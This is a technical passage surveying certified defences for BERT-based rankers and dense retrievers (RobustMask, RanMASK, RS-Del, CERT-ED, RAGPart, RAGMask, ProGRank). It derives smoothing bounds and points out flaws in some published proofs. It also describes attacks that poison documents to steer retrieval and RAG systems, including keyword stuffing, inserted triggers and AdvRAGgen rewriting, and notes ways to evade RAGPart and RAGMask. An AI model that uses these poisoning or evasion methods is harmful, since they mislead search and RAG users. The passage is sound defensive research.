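In December 2025, Liu and colleagues applied masking to rankers with RobustMask. The smoothed ranker scores a document by averaging the base ranker's scores over many masked copies of it, leaving the query unmasked.

### How far can a smoothed score rise?

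Let a document $d$ have $T$ words. For each copy, the defender draws a set $V$ of $k$ positions, with all such sets equally likely, and hides every word outside $V$. Write $d_V$ for the copy and $f(q,d_V)$ for its score, which lies between 0 and 1. The smoothed score is

$$\bar f(q,d)=\frac{1}{\binom Tk}\sum_V f(q,d_V).$$

Now an attacker changes the words at a set $C$ of $R$ positions, which turns $d$ into $d'$. If $V$ and $C$ have no position in common, the mask hides every changed word, so $d_V$ and $d'_V$ are the same text and get the same score. These copies cancel when one smoothed score is subtracted from the other:

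$$\bar f(q,d')-\bar f(q,d)=\frac{1}{\binom Tk}\sum_{V\cap C\neq\emptyset}\big[f(q,d'_V)-f(q,d_V)\big].$$

Each bracket is at most 1, so the rise is at most the share of copies that show at least one changed word. There are $\binom{T-R}{k}$ ways to choose all $k$ visible positions from the $T-R$ unchanged ones. The share of copies that show a change is therefore

$$D=1-\frac{\binom{T-R}{k}}{\binom Tk},\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar f(q,d')\le\min\big(\bar f(q,d)+D,\;1\big).$$

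This is Levine and Feizi's theorem with scores in place of class probabilities. They proved that each class's probability can move by at most $D$ in either direction. For a ranking, only upward movement matters. If every document below rank K has the same $D$, the top K are safe whenever the margin is larger than $D$.

For an average MS MARCO passage of 58 words, suppose the defender hides about 30% of the words and leaves 41 visible. One changed word is then visible in 41 of every 58 copies, so $D\approx0.71$. Three changed words all stay hidden with probability

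$$\frac{17}{58}\cdot\frac{16}{57}\cdot\frac{15}{56}\approx0.022,$$

which gives $D\approx0.98$. Since no margin can exceed 1, this masking rate certifies almost nothing. Hiding more words helps:

| Words hidden | Words visible | $D$ for 1 change | $D$ for 3 changes | $D$ for 17 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 41 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 23 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 52 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
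| 57 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

With six visible words, certifying against seventeen changes, about 30% of the passage, requires a margin of about 0.89. The document at rank K would need a smoothed score of at least 0.89 and the next document a score close to zero, although the ranker receives only a tenth of each text. With one visible word the required margin falls to 0.29, but a ranker can hardly estimate relevance from a single word.

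In the earlier example, the margin between the forum answer and the advertisement for an egg storage box was 0.17. If the scores were smoothed using copies with six visible words, and both lower documents had 58 words, the top three would be safe against any change to one word. They would not be certified against two changes, because $D\approx0.20$ exceeds the margin.

The proof depends on two details of the masking. The choice of visible positions must not depend on the words, because otherwise the edit would change how often each set $V$ occurs. Zeng and colleagues also tried a variant that preferentially hides words with low probability under a language model, reasoning that an attacker probably put them there. They used it only in tests against known attacks, and the formula for $D$ does not apply to it. The mask must also leave no trace of the hidden word. BERT splits rare words into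 several pieces, so using one mask symbol per piece would reveal the number of pieces, and two masked copies that should be identical could differ. Masking whole words before splitting them avoids this.

### Could a cleverer argument give a smaller bound?

As with CertDR, a defender who knows only the original document's smoothed score cannot do better, because the base ranker might give every new copy a score of 1. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, proved the corresponding result for detectors of harmful prompts, where the attacker wants to push a score down. In their version the defender hides each token (a word or piece of a word) independently with probability $m$, so the share of copies that show at least one of $R$ changed tokens is $1-m^R$. If the original's smoothed score is $p$, the lowest value the attacker can force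 is

$$\max\big(0,\;p-(1-m^R)\big).$$

The quantity $m^R$ shrinks exponentially as $R$ grows. Even at a masking probability of 0.9, it is 0.73 for three changes and 0.17 for seventeen.

Replacing words with random words instead of a mask symbol gives a slightly better bound. The defender might draw the attacker's word by chance, so a copy containing that word could have come from the original text, which is impossible with masking. The copies of the original and attacked texts therefore overlap more. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses random replacement for this reason against attacks that append text to a prompt. However, Chen and colleagues showed that the two bounds converge as the vocabulary grows. With random replacement, they certified a harmful-prompt detector built on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens.

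A defender who knows more than a document's average score can also tighten the bound, because the attacker's edit replaces the scores of the copies it alters. Let $b$ be the average score of the original copies that show at least one of the $R$ attacked positions. The edit removes $Db$ and adds at most $D$, so the document's score rises by at most $D(1-b)$. If every masked copy of a document scores 0.30, three changes with six visible words raise its score by at most $0.28\times0.70\approx0.20$ instead of 0.28. In general, the defender doesn't know which positions the attacker will choose and has to use the smallest possible $b$. The improvement is also small for documents that already score close to zero, because the edit removes little from their scores.

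### RanMASK's extra factor

Zeng and colleagues also tried to sharpen Levine and Feizi's bound, by multiplying $D$ by a factor $\beta$. Let $p$ be the share of a text's masked copies that the base classifier assigns to the correct class. They proved that an edit can reduce $p$ by at most $\beta D$, where $\beta$ is the share of correct answers among the copies of the *original* text that show at least one attacked position. The bound holds because an edit can lower $p$ only through copies that were classified correctly before it. Setting $\beta=1$ gives Levine and Feizi's bound.

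The difficulty is in estimating $\beta$. The attacker chooses which positions to change, so a certificate has to use the largest $\beta$ over all choices of positions. Zeng and colleagues instead averaged $\beta$ over randomly chosen positions. They found almost no difference between this average and $p$ on AG News and SST2, so they used $p$ as $\beta$ from then on.

That agreement would appear with any classifier. Every masked copy shows exactly $k$ words, so a random set of attacked positions is equally likely to overlap with any copy. Averaging over random sets therefore gives every copy the same weight, and the average equals $p$, apart from sampling error. The comparison contains no information about the positions an attacker would choose.

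Setting $\beta$ to $p$ can produce a false certificate. Suppose a 20-word review has seven visible words per copy, so the word "love" is visible in 35% of the copies. The classifier labels all of those copies positive, along with enough of the others to bring the total to 80%, so $p=0.80$. With $\beta=p$, changing one word appears to lower that total by at most $0.80\times0.35=0.28$, leaving at least 52%. Because that is still a majority, RanMASK would certify the review against any one-word change. But if the attacker replaces "love" with a word that makes the classifier label a copy negative whenever the word is visible, the total falls by 35 points to 45%, and the review's label changes.

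The error may be modest on realistic texts. Zeng and colleagues reported that, with 90% of the words hidden, they certified more than half of the AG News test texts against any five changed words, at 95% confidence. Five words were about 11% of a typical text, which suggests a length of about 44 words, four of them visible. At that length, ignoring sampling error, the RanMASK test certifies five changes if $p$ is above 0.825. The sound test with $\beta=1$ needs $p$ above 0.894 for five changes and above 0.827 for four, so the shortcut certifies about one more changed word here. Zeng and colleagues describe $\beta$ as far less than 1, but their substitution sets it equal to the vote share, which has to be high for a text to be certified at all.

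*MaskPure* (2024), another defence for text classifiers, later used the same approximation. Chen and colleagues discuss Zeng and colleagues' extra factor without calling it wrong. They note that their own tightness result assumes the defender knows only $p$, so any smaller bound needs more information. A valid $\beta$ would provide that information, but averaging over random positions just gives $p$ again.

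If only one word is changed, the defender can compute a sound version by estimating $\beta$ separately for each of the $T$ words and using the largest estimate, with a confidence allowance that covers all the estimates together. If several words are changed, there are too many combinations to check one by one, so the defender needs a further bound.

### RobustMask's printed theorem

RobustMask's theorem puts two factors in front of $D$. As printed in the December 2025 version, it bounds the rise in the smoothed score by

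$$\alpha\cdot\beta\cdot D,\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{\binom Tk},$$

where $\beta$ is now the average score of masked copies of the *attacked* document.

For 58 words with 41 visible, there are about $2\times10^{14}$ possible sets of visible positions, so $\alpha$ is about $5\times10^{-15}$. The theorem therefore implies, wrongly, that no edit can noticeably change any document's score. Suppose a ranker scores a copy 1 if the word "boiled" is visible and 0 otherwise, and the advertisement does not contain this word. The advertisement's smoothed score is then 0. If the seller replaces one word with "boiled", the new word is visible in 41 of every 58 copies, so the smoothed score rises to 0.71. This rise equals the sound bound for one change and far exceeds the printed bound, which is practically zero.

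The error is in the last step of the proof, which bounds a sum over all the copies that show a changed word. Each copy has weight $\alpha$ in the sum, and these weights add up to $D$. Liu and colleagues correctly replace the sum of the weights with $D$, but then multiply by $\alpha$ again, which counts the sampling probability twice. The proof also has a misprint that omits the leading "$1-$" from $D$ at one point, but the theorem states $D$ correctly.

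Without $\alpha$, the bound becomes $\beta D$. This is valid if $\beta$ is the average score of the attacked copies that show at least one changed word. In the "boiled" example that average is 1, so the bound is 0.71, which is correct. But the theorem statement describes $\beta$ as the average over masked copies of the attacked text in general. That average is 0.71, so the bound would be $0.71\times0.71\approx0.50$, which is again too low.

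Under any of the definitions, the defender cannot measure $\beta$, because it depends on words that the attacker hasn't written yet. RanMASK's factor, by contrast, concerns the original text, which the defender has. Liu and colleagues' estimation procedure takes a document, picks random positions, treats them as the attacked ones, and averages the scores of copies that show at least one of them. It never chooses replacement words. If the input is the original document, the result is that document's smoothed score, for the same reason as in RanMASK.

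Using this score as $\beta$ gives absurd guarantees, because it bounds the attacked document's score by $\bar f(q,d)\,(1+D)$, which is never more than twice the original score. An advertisement with a smoothed score of 0.05 could then never score above 0.10, even if the seller replaced every word. But by doing so, the seller could copy the top result, if it has the same length, and receive its score.

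Liu and colleagues argue that their bound improves on Levine and Feizi's because $\beta$ must be less than 1. But a defender needs a proven upper limit on $\beta$ over all possible attacks, and for an arbitrary ranker the only such limit is 1.

The choice of formula makes an enormous difference. For 17 changes to a 58-word passage with six visible words, and with 0.30 as an example value of $\beta$, the required margins are:

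| Formula | Required margin |
|---|---|
| $\alpha\beta D$, as printed | about 0.000000007 |
| $\beta D$, without $\alpha$ | 0.27 |
| $D$, the sound bound | 0.89 |

It is unclear which formula produced the published certificates. The printed algorithm raises the number of changed words step by step until the margin is smaller than $\alpha\beta D$. With the printed $\alpha$, a query with almost any positive margin would pass every step, and the certified share of changed words would be 100%. Liu and colleagues report limited shares that grow with the masking rate, so their program probably uses a different formula from the printed one. The December 2025 version does not link to code that would settle this.

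If the program used $D$ alone, the certificates would be sound apart from sampling error and the treatment of lower documents. If it used $\beta D$ with an estimated $\beta$, some certificates may be false, and the claim of robustness to changes in up to 30% of a document's words would be unproven. RobustMask could still withstand real attacks, but experiments would have to test that. Correcting the certificates would take little computation, because the smoothed scores stay the same and only the comparison with the margin changes.

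The printed algorithm also compares two sample averages without allowing for sampling error. Zeng and colleagues did allow for it in RanMASK, where they scored 5,000 copies per text and used a standard lower confidence limit for $p$. Liu and colleagues' program may include a similar step, because they say in their discussion that the model may decline to certify a query for lack of statistical significance. With 1,000 copies per document, the allowance used for CertDR would add 0.086 to the required margin.

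### Pairwise training

Liu and colleagues train the base ranker on pairs of documents. Each training example consists of a query, a more relevant document and a less relevant one, both with words hidden at random. A BERT model reads the query together with each document in turn, using the same weights for both, and a final layer turns each reading into a vector of two numbers, $\mathbf s_i$ and $\mathbf s_j$. The loss for documents $i$ and $j$ is

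$$-\,y_{ij}\log\operatorname{softmax}(\mathbf s_i-\mathbf s_j),$$

where softmax converts the two differences into probabilities and $y_{ij}$ marks which document is the more relevant. Half of the examples present the documents in reverse order, so the model cannot learn to prefer whichever comes first.

Training in this way teaches the model to compare masked documents, which suits a certificate that depends on the difference between two scores, but it does not change the proof. When the trained model ranks documents, it still scores each one separately (pointwise), by converting the last number of its vector to a value between 0 and 1.

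The paper is less clear about how the masked copies combine into a decision. Liu and colleagues describe a vote, in which the model judges many masked versions of a pair and the majority decides, but they also define the smoothed score as an average, and the certificate uses the average. The two can disagree about a list. Suppose three documents each have three equally likely scores, depending on which words are visible:

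- A: 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9
- B: 0.1, 0.6 or 0.8
- C: 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7

With independent masks, A beats B in five of the nine combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. A vote therefore gives no consistent order, and a proof that A stays ahead of B would not show how either compares with C. Averages always give a consistent order, although in this example all three averages are equal.

### Does checking ranks K and K+1 cover the rest of the list?

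RobustMask's certificate compares only the documents at ranks K and K+1. With averaged scores, every lower document starts at or below the score of $d_{K+1}$, so checking $d_{K+1}$ would be enough if the same upper bound on the attacker's score increase applied to all of them. Liu and colleagues assume this in their proof when they move the term $\alpha\beta D$ outside the maximum over lower documents. But $D$ depends on a document's length, and $\beta$ may too if the defender estimates it separately for each document.

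If the attacker may change a fixed number of words and the masking rate is the same for all documents, $D$ varies little with document length. With 90% of the words hidden and three words changed, $D$ is 0.28 for a 58-word passage and 0.27 for a 200-word one. If the attacker may instead change a fixed *share* of the words, $D$ rises quickly with length, because a longer document has more changed words and more visible ones. RobustMask reports its certified radius as a share of the words.

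Consider a limit of 5% of the words, again with 90% hidden, and suppose the document at rank 3 has a smoothed score of 0.78:

| Rank | Length | Changed words | Smoothed score | $D$ | Highest score after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58 words | 3 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 200 words | 10 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The document at rank 4 cannot reach 0.78, so a test of only ranks 3 and 4 certifies the query. But the bound for the document at rank 5 allows it to overtake. Checking only two ranks can therefore produce a certificate that the proof does not support, even with the correct formula for $D$.

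The defender can cover the whole list by checking each lower document separately, as in CertDR's unsimplified condition, with the document's own $D$ in place of $o_d$. The smoothed ranker has already scored these documents to produce the list, and each $D$ takes one line of arithmetic, so the full check adds little work beyond a sampling allowance that covers all the scores. Comparing the margin with the largest $D$ below rank K would also be sound, but it would lose certificates, as CertDR's simplified test does.

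## Do the guarantees cover text inserted into a document?

CertDR and RobustMask compare the original and edited documents position by position, so their certificates apply only if the attacker replaces words and leaves the others where they were. Suppose the advertisement reads "Keep your eggs fresh in our storage box", and the seller puts "boiled" in front and drops the last word to keep the length at eight:

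| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | keep | your | eggs | fresh | in | our | storage | box |
| After | boiled | keep | your | eggs | fresh | in | our | storage |

Every position now holds a different word, so the Hamming distance is eight, the largest possible value. The edit distance is only two (one insertion and one deletion). If the seller keeps the last word, the texts have different lengths and the Hamming distance is undefined. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) points out that inserting a single word voids any certificate against substitutions.

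### Inserted triggers in RobustMask's tests

Liu and colleagues nevertheless tested RobustMask against attacks that insert text, such as keyword stuffing, which copies the query into the document. They put the inserted text at the start of the document, cut the same length from the end, and treated the result as word replacement. This keeps the document's length the same but changes the word at nearly every position. The attacks could add at most 5% of a document's length, or about three words for a 58-word passage. Overwriting the first three words of that passage would give a Hamming distance of three, but inserting three words at the start gives a distance close to 58. The largest change for which Liu and colleagues claim a certificate is 30%, or about 17 words.

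The masking proof fails for inserted text because it pairs copies with the same positions unmasked, and an insertion shifts the words after it, so those positions hold different words. Pairing each copy with a shifted one doesn't help, because the mask symbols stay in the text and show where the gaps are.

The results on inserted text are therefore empirical. On TREC DL 2019, keyword stuffing succeeded 92.9% of the time against an ordinary BERT ranker and 11.9% of the time against RobustMask with 90% of the words hidden. (The table's caption calls these figures defence success rates, but Liu and colleagues discuss them as attack success rates.) A plausible reason for the drop is that most masked copies hide much of the inserted text, and moving the remaining words by a few positions may hardly affect a language model's score. But the tests cover only particular attacks, and the certificate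 doesn't rule out a more effective attack.

### Deleting words instead of masking them

A defender can avoid the problem by deleting words instead of replacing them with a mask symbol. If the seller inserts "boiled" and a random copy omits it, that copy could also have come from the original advertisement.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea, called randomized deletion, to build a certified defence for sequence classifiers. It deletes each element of the sequence independently with probability $p$ and joins the remaining elements in their original order. The classifier labels many such copies, and the smoothed classifier uses the resulting vote shares. The certificate covers insertions and substitutions as well as deletions, because smoothing only requires that similar inputs produce similar distributions of copies, and deletion alone achieves this.

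For insertions the proof is short. Suppose the attacker adds $i$ words to a document $d$, giving $d'$. All the added words disappear with probability $p^i$, and the copies in which this happens have exactly the same distribution as copies of $d$. If $\bar f$ is the average score over the random copies and each score lies between 0 and 1, then

$$\bar f(d')\le p^i\,\bar f(d)+(1-p^i).$$

For other edits, Huang and colleagues use the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Any copy that keeps only words from this series can arise from either text. Its probability differs between them only because one text may have more words to delete than the other. If the attacker inserts $i$ words, deletes $e$ and substitutes $s$, the general upper bound is

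$$\bar f(d')\le p^{\,i-e}\,\bar f(d)+1-p^{\,s+i}.$$

The first term bounds the contribution of the shared copies, and $1-p^{s+i}$ is the probability that a copy of $d'$ contains at least one new word. Huang and colleagues state this upper bound for class probabilities in the CERT-ED paper. They count the edits needed to turn the attacked text back into the original, so an attacker's insertion counts as a deletion in their notation.

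Standard smoothing proofs find the worst possible classifier exactly, but Huang and colleagues found this intractable for edit distance. Their general bound may therefore be looser than necessary, although it is still valid.

### How many edits have these methods certified?

The RS-Del paper tested the method on malware detection, where an attacker changes bytes in a harmful program so that a detector passes it as safe. The results on one collection of Windows programs were:

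| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 98.9% | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |

These medians are close to the largest values the formula allows. With two classes and the usual majority rule, even a unanimous vote certifies at most $\ln(1/2)/\ln p$ edits, rounded down. That gives 6 at 90% deletion, 68 at 99% and 138 at 99.5%. So for at least half of the files, the deletion rate limited the certificate more than uncertainty in the vote did.

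Such high deletion rates are possible because programs are long. The median radius of 137 bytes was about 0.06% of a file, which suggests files of roughly 250,000 bytes. Deleting 99.5% of such a file leaves more than a thousand bytes, but the same rate usually leaves nothing of a 58-word passage.

CERT-ED extended the method to texts with any number of classes. Huang and colleagues compared it with RanMASK, the masking defence for text classifiers, after deleting or masking 80%, 90% or 95% of the words. Their main results for each dataset were:

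| Dataset | Average words | Undefended accuracy | CERT-ED accuracy | RanMASK accuracy | Median edits, CERT-ED | Median substitutions, RanMASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 2 | 2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 86.9% | 2 | 2 |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 6 | 6 |
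| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 90.1% | 8 | 7 |

A radius of six edits is a stronger guarantee than a radius of six substitutions, because it covers all the same texts and many more. The certificates are still small, since two to eight words is less than a typical sentence. Masking was more accurate only on AG News, which has the shortest texts. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because masks preserve a text's length, which may be informative when there are few words.

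Huang and colleagues also attacked both defences, CERT-ED and RanMASK, with BAE-I, which inserts words. On IMDB, the undefended classifier was right 28.1% of the time under this attack, compared with 71.1% for CERT-ED and 81.9% for RanMASK, even though RanMASK has no certificate for insertions. They attribute such results partly to RanMASK being about three times slower, which means attacks with a ten-minute limit can try fewer texts against it. RobustMask's good results against inserted triggers therefore aren't evidence that its certificate covers them.

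*Text-CRS* (2023) instead used a separate smoothing method for each of four word operations: substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. It reported better certified accuracy than earlier methods for substitution and set the first benchmarks for the other three. Huang and colleagues object that its guarantees cover only some of the texts within a given edit distance. By their analysis, it cannot certify even one arbitrary edit to a text of more than two words. Its certificates may still hold for the narrower attacks they describe but can't replace an edit-distance certificate.

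### What could a deletion-smoothed ranker certify?

Huang and colleagues tested only classifiers, but their upper bound extends directly to rankers. They do not report this extension, which is derived here. Let $\bar f(q,d)$ be the average score of randomly shortened copies of document $d$ for the unchanged query $q$, with every score between 0 and 1.

Suppose the attacker may make any $r$ edits. Replacing an insertion with a substitution leaves $s+i$ unchanged and raises the factor $p^{i-e}$, so the bound is largest with no insertions. With only substitutions and deletions, it becomes

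$$1+p^{-e}\big(\bar f(q,d)-p^r\big).$$

This is below 1 only if $\bar f(q,d)<p^r$, and then it is largest when $e=0$. Substitutions are therefore the worst case, and

$$\bar f(q,d')\le\min\big(\bar f(q,d)+1-p^r,\;1\big).$$

If the margin exceeds $1-p^r$, no lower-ranked document can enter the top K, even if each one receives any $r$ edits. As with synonym swaps, a classifier needs twice this margin.

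| Words deleted | Average words left of 58 | Edits certified, margin 0.17 | Edits certified, margin 0.50 | Edits certified, margin 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.6 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 90% | 5.8 | 1 | 6 | 21 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 3 | 13 | 44 |

The bound that covers insertions requires almost the same margin as the bound for masking. Three arbitrary edits require a margin of 0.27 at 90% deletion, while three substitutions require 0.28 when masking leaves six of 58 words visible. The attack in RobustMask's tests, which inserts three words at the front and cuts three from the end, also requires 0.27, because $i=e=3$ and $s=0$.

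How much ranking quality drops depends on how well a ranker can judge a passage from a few of its words, with nothing to mark where the others were removed. The classification results are encouraging for long texts, but the average MS MARCO passage is short, closer in length to an AG News item, so only ranking experiments can show how large the drop would be.

The guarantee can be much better if the defender knows which kind of edit to expect. This example assumes that the earlier scores, 0.78 for the forum answer at rank 3 and 0.61 for the advertisement at rank 4, are averages at 90% deletion. The last column allows 0.043 per score, as before, for the sampling error from using 1,000 copies of each document.

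| Permitted edits | Highest possible score after $n$ edits | Edits certified, exact scores | Edits certified, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions only | $1-0.9^n(1-0.61)$ | 5 | 2 |
| Deletions only | $0.61/0.9^n$ | 2 | 1 |
| Substitutions only | $0.61+1-0.9^n$ | 1 | 0 |
| Any kind | $0.61+1-0.9^n$ | 1 | 0 |

Insertions do the least damage here because all the original words remain in the document. A new word can raise only the scores of copies that show it, and many of those copies already scored well.

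Independent deletion also removes a problem with RobustMask's test, which compares only the documents at ranks K and K+1 even though masking requires a separate check of each lower document. For a fixed number of edits, the deletion bound doesn't depend on a document's length and never decreases as the document's original score rises, so checking the document at rank K+1 covers every document below it. If the limit is a share of the words, the defender must still check each document separately.

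### Can the guarantee cover whole sentences?

Current attacks on dense retrievers can add whole sentences to a document, chosen to bring it closer to those the retriever already returns for the query. These attacks can lift irrelevant documents from far down the ranking, where word swaps have little effect. The attacker only needs to query the system and see its results.

A guarantee that counts inserted words individually gives little protection against such attacks. A 20-word sentence counts as 20 insertions, and if each word is deleted with 90% probability, at least one of the 20 remains in 88% of the copies. The advertisement's score could then rise from 0.61 to 0.95.

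A defender could instead delete whole sentences at random. Huang and colleagues note that their proof also holds when the sequence elements are larger blocks, such as machine instructions instead of bytes. The same derivation applied to sentences gives a certificate against inserted sentences of any length. With 90% deletion and exact scores, the advertisement would withstand five inserted sentences, just as it withstood five inserted words.

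This suits long documents better than short passages. At 20 words per sentence, an average MS MARCO document of 1,129 words has about 56 sentences, and each copy keeps five or six of them. A 58-word passage has about three sentences, and 73% of its copies would be empty. The attacker influences where sentences end, so the limit has to count the blocks that the defender's splitting rule produces after the edit. If the rule splits at full stops, an insertion with ten full stops counts as about ten sentences.

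### Splitting documents and voting

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, December 2025) describes RAGPart, a defence for dense retrievers that also relies on the attacker affecting only part of a document. RAGPart splits each document into $N$ fragments, turns each fragment into a vector, and averages the vectors of every subset of $k$ fragments, which gives $\binom Nk$ vectors per document. Each subset has its own database, which holds that subset's average for every document in the collection. The retriever takes the top $K$ documents from each database and returns the $K$ that appear most often.

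With $N=5$ and $k=3$, there are ten databases and therefore ten lists. If two fragments of a document contain malicious text, nine of its ten averages include at least one of them. But Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that averaging dilutes a single malicious fragment enough to make it harmless, so they count an average as poisoned only if it includes at least two. For a document with $n_p$ malicious fragments, they require fewer than half of the averages to be poisoned:

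$$\binom Nk-\binom{N-n_p}{k}-n_p\binom{N-n_p}{k-1}<\frac12\binom Nk.$$

For $N=5$, $k=3$ and $n_p=2$, the left side is $10-1-6=3$, so the condition holds. With three malicious fragments, the left side is 7 and the condition fails. For $n_a$ malicious documents, the fraction ½ becomes $1/(n_a+1)$, assuming also that each list contains at most one of them. With two malicious fragments per document, the condition still holds for up to two malicious documents, but not for three.

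The dilution assumption is unproven and can fail. When similarity is a dot product, an average vector's similarity to the query is the average of the fragments' similarities. Suppose one malicious fragment has a similarity of 1 and two harmless fragments have 0.3 each. Their average is 0.53, which is enough to enter the list if the document at rank K has 0.50. With $k=1$, a setting Pathmanathan and colleagues also tested, nothing dilutes the malicious fragment.

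Voting also causes a problem when it has to select several documents. RAGPart draws on partition-and-aggregate defences, in which each part of the data votes for one answer and the majority decides. An attacker who controls a minority of the parts cannot overturn a large enough majority. To get onto a top-K list, however, a malicious document needs only more votes than the document with the fewest votes on it.

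Suppose K = 3, and the attacker controls three of the ten lists. Two good documents appear in all ten lists. In the seven unaffected lists, four other documents split third place, with 2, 2, 2 and 1 votes. The malicious document gets three votes and enters the final top three, even though fewer than half of the averages are poisoned. The formal condition excludes this case by assuming that all lists contain the same documents when there is no attack.

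Pathmanathan and colleagues say that using lists of one document restores the original guarantee but can greatly reduce usefulness. If all ten lists originally name the same document, that document keeps seven votes against the attacker's three. The lists must largely agree for this to work, because seven votes split among four documents could still lose to three.

A defender could check the actual votes for each query instead. This is again a derivation. Suppose an edit alters $x$ of a document's averages. It can add at most $x$ votes to that document and take at most $x$ from any other. The document therefore stays out of the top K if it originally had more than $2x$ fewer votes than the document in place K. This holds for lists of any length and needs no assumption about dilution, provided that $x$ counts every average that includes an altered fragment:

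$$x=\binom Nk-\binom{N-n_p}{k}.$$

Averaging makes this guarantee harder to obtain. With five fragments and $k=1$, one altered fragment affects one of the five lists, so a lead of three votes is enough. With $k=3$, it affects six of the ten lists, so the lead would have to exceed twelve votes, which is impossible with only ten lists.

The guarantee also depends on how the defender splits the document. If the fragments have equal lengths, a few words inserted at the front move every boundary and may alter all $N$ fragments. A strict proof would have to count them all, even if only one contains malicious text. If a fixed rule instead assigned each sentence to a fragment based only on that sentence's words, an inserted sentence would affect only one fragment. But if the whole document is malicious, no fragment is clean, so $n_p=N$ and neither condition can hold.

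### Perturbing passages to detect attacks

The companion method, RAGMask, looks for text that contributes an unusually large amount to a document's similarity to the query. It first retrieves more documents than it needs and masks short segments of each one in turn. If masking a segment lowers the similarity by at least a threshold $\delta$, the method removes that segment. It then reranks the documents by their remaining text.

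Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defences by adding malicious text to irrelevant documents. Their strongest attack, AdvRAGgen, uses a language model to rewrite a document so that the retriever returns it for a chosen query. The table shows their results on Natural Questions, a collection of questions with Wikipedia passages, with $N=5$ and $k=3$ for RAGPart. The middle columns give the share of queries for which, without an attack, the system found at least one relevant document. The last three give the share for which it returned at least one malicious document.

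| Retriever | Relevant found, undefended | RAGPart | RAGMask | AdvRAGgen success, undefended | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% | 91% | 6% | 8% |
| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% | 79% | 3% | 8% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% | 70% | 5% | 7% |

Both defences stop most of these attacks, but they also retrieve substantially fewer relevant documents. With ANCE, RAGPart finds a relevant document for only a third as many queries as ANCE does without the defence. The RAGMask results for ordinary retrieval and for attacks may also come from different settings, because the tables list a mask of one token for ordinary retrieval and ten for the attacks.

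Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that an attacker could hardly overcome RAGPart's averaging, because that would take a vector of unusual length. But an attacker who knows about the defence could avoid needing such a vector by putting malicious text in most of the fragments. RAGMask can harm good documents, because the words that make them relevant also raise their similarity, and it removes influential text. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions, a threshold of 0.01 with ten-token masks cut AdvRAGgen's success rate from 95% to 7%, but the share of queries with a relevant document fell from 74% to 66%. With a threshold of 0.1, that share stayed at 74%, but 49% of the attacks succeeded.

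*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) measures how stable a passage's score is by hiding random words or switching off random parts of the retriever. After each change, it calculates how the similarity score between the query and the passage would respond to small adjustments of a few of the retriever's parameters. If these responses vary a lot between runs, it lowers the passage's score, on the theory that attackers often make a passage retrievable through a few fragile features. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, the poison hit rate for the top 50 results fell to around 30%.

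Yin and colleagues say they don't guarantee that every poisoned passage is unstable. Neither ProGRank nor RAGMask has a proven limit on how far an edit can raise a document's final score. Both methods rely on malicious text reacting differently from ordinary text, so an attacker can try to write malicious text that reacts like ordinary text.

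## What can be guaranteed when documents are ranked by comparing embeddings?

A dense retriever ranks documents by how similar their embeddings (vectors) are to the query's. An edit can change a document's score only by moving its vector, so a proven limit on that movement also bounds the document's rank. Researchers have proved such limits for image search, where the size of a change to a picture is easy to define. The geometry in these proofs also applies to text, but their method of limiting the vector's movement does not.

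### From movement to rank

Suppose the query's embedding $u$ and a document's embedding $e$ both have length 1, and the retriever scores the document by the dot product $u\cdot e$, which lies between −1 and 1. If an edit moves the document's embedding to $e'$, the score changes by

$$u\cdot e'-u\cdot e=u\cdot(e'-e)\le\|e'-e\|.$$

A passage's score cannot rise by more than its embedding moves. If the scores of the egg passages are dot products, the advertisement at 0.61 stays below the forum answer at 0.78 as long as the advertisement's embedding moves by less than 0.17, the difference between the two scores.

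An attacker who can change the query has an easier task, because one change can both lower the forum answer's score and raise the advertisement's. The order is then safe if the query's embedding moves by less than 0.085, half the margin. The same limit applies to each document's embedding if the attacker can edit both documents.

### RetrievalGuard

*RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) gave the first certificate of this kind for image search. The attacker alters the query image, and the guarantee concerns Recall@1, the share of queries whose nearest image in the collection belongs to the same class as the query, for instance because both show the same product. The nearest image may change as long as its class does not.

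For a query image $x$ and an embedding function $g$, the minimum margin is

$$d(x)=\min_{y\ \text{in another class}}\|g(x)-g(y)\|-\min_{y\ \text{in the same class}}\|g(x)-g(y)\|.$$

If the query's embedding is at distance 0.6 from the nearest picture of the right product and 1.0 from the nearest picture of any other product, then $d=0.4$. The query's embedding would have to move by at least $d/2=0.2$ before a wrong product could come first.

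The next step is to limit how far the embedding moves when the picture changes. An ordinary network gives no useful limit, so RetrievalGuard applies randomized smoothing and averages the embeddings of many noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\,h(x+z),$$

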